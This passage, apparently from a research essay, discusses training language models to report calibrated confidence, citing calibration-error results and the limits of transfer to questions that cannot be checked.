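With the correct weights, Damani and colleagues greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. They measured calibration error as the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. On questions like those in training, a model trained only on correctness had an error of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%, while one trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%. On six other datasets, their errors were 0.46 and 0.21, respectively, compared with 0.40 for the original model.

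### What training on checkable questions threatens

Damani and colleagues limited their maths training to problems with numerical answers, because a program can check these almost perfectly. This restriction does not distort incentives during training, because they choose the problems before the model answers them and the program grades every answer. The revelation probability is therefore 1 whatever confidence the model states.

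The restriction also avoids noisy labels, which would teach the model to predict the program's verdict instead of whether its answer was correct.

But positivity fails for questions that no one can check. If nobody can grade a model's judgement of whether a policy would have worked, training can't directly reward honest confidence in that judgement. The model's confidence then depends on how well its training on checkable questions carries over. The error of 0.21 on other datasets shows that calibration carried over only partly. The questions in those datasets also had known answers, so the result is little evidence of how honest or accurate the model's confidence would be on questions that can't be checked.

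Studies also disagree about what transfers to new data. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that calibration transferred to new fields, but discrimination, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, did not. Damani and colleagues' model did nearly the opposite. Its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on other datasets, but the probability that it gave a correct answer more confidence than a wrong one hardly changed (0.69 to 0.68). *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reported that, on programming problems, models trained by the same method mostly used a few confidence values and gave the same ones to right and wrong answers.

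The choice of training questions can also bias confidence on questions that are easy to check. Damani and colleagues left out maths problems that another model solved more than 70% of the time. Suppose a model solves 90% of one kind of problem and 30% of another, but can't tell the two kinds apart. If both kinds are equally common, its confidence should be 60%. If the filter removes the easier kind, training rewards a confidence of 30%, which is right for the training set but too low for the full set.

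Forecasting questions let developers train models on events whose outcomes nobody knew when the questions were written. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), models trained with various proper scores had lower Brier losses and calibration errors than the original model on 965 new questions. But developers have to choose training questions carefully, because training on every question that has already resolved would reward the model for overestimating the probability of events that can happen early.
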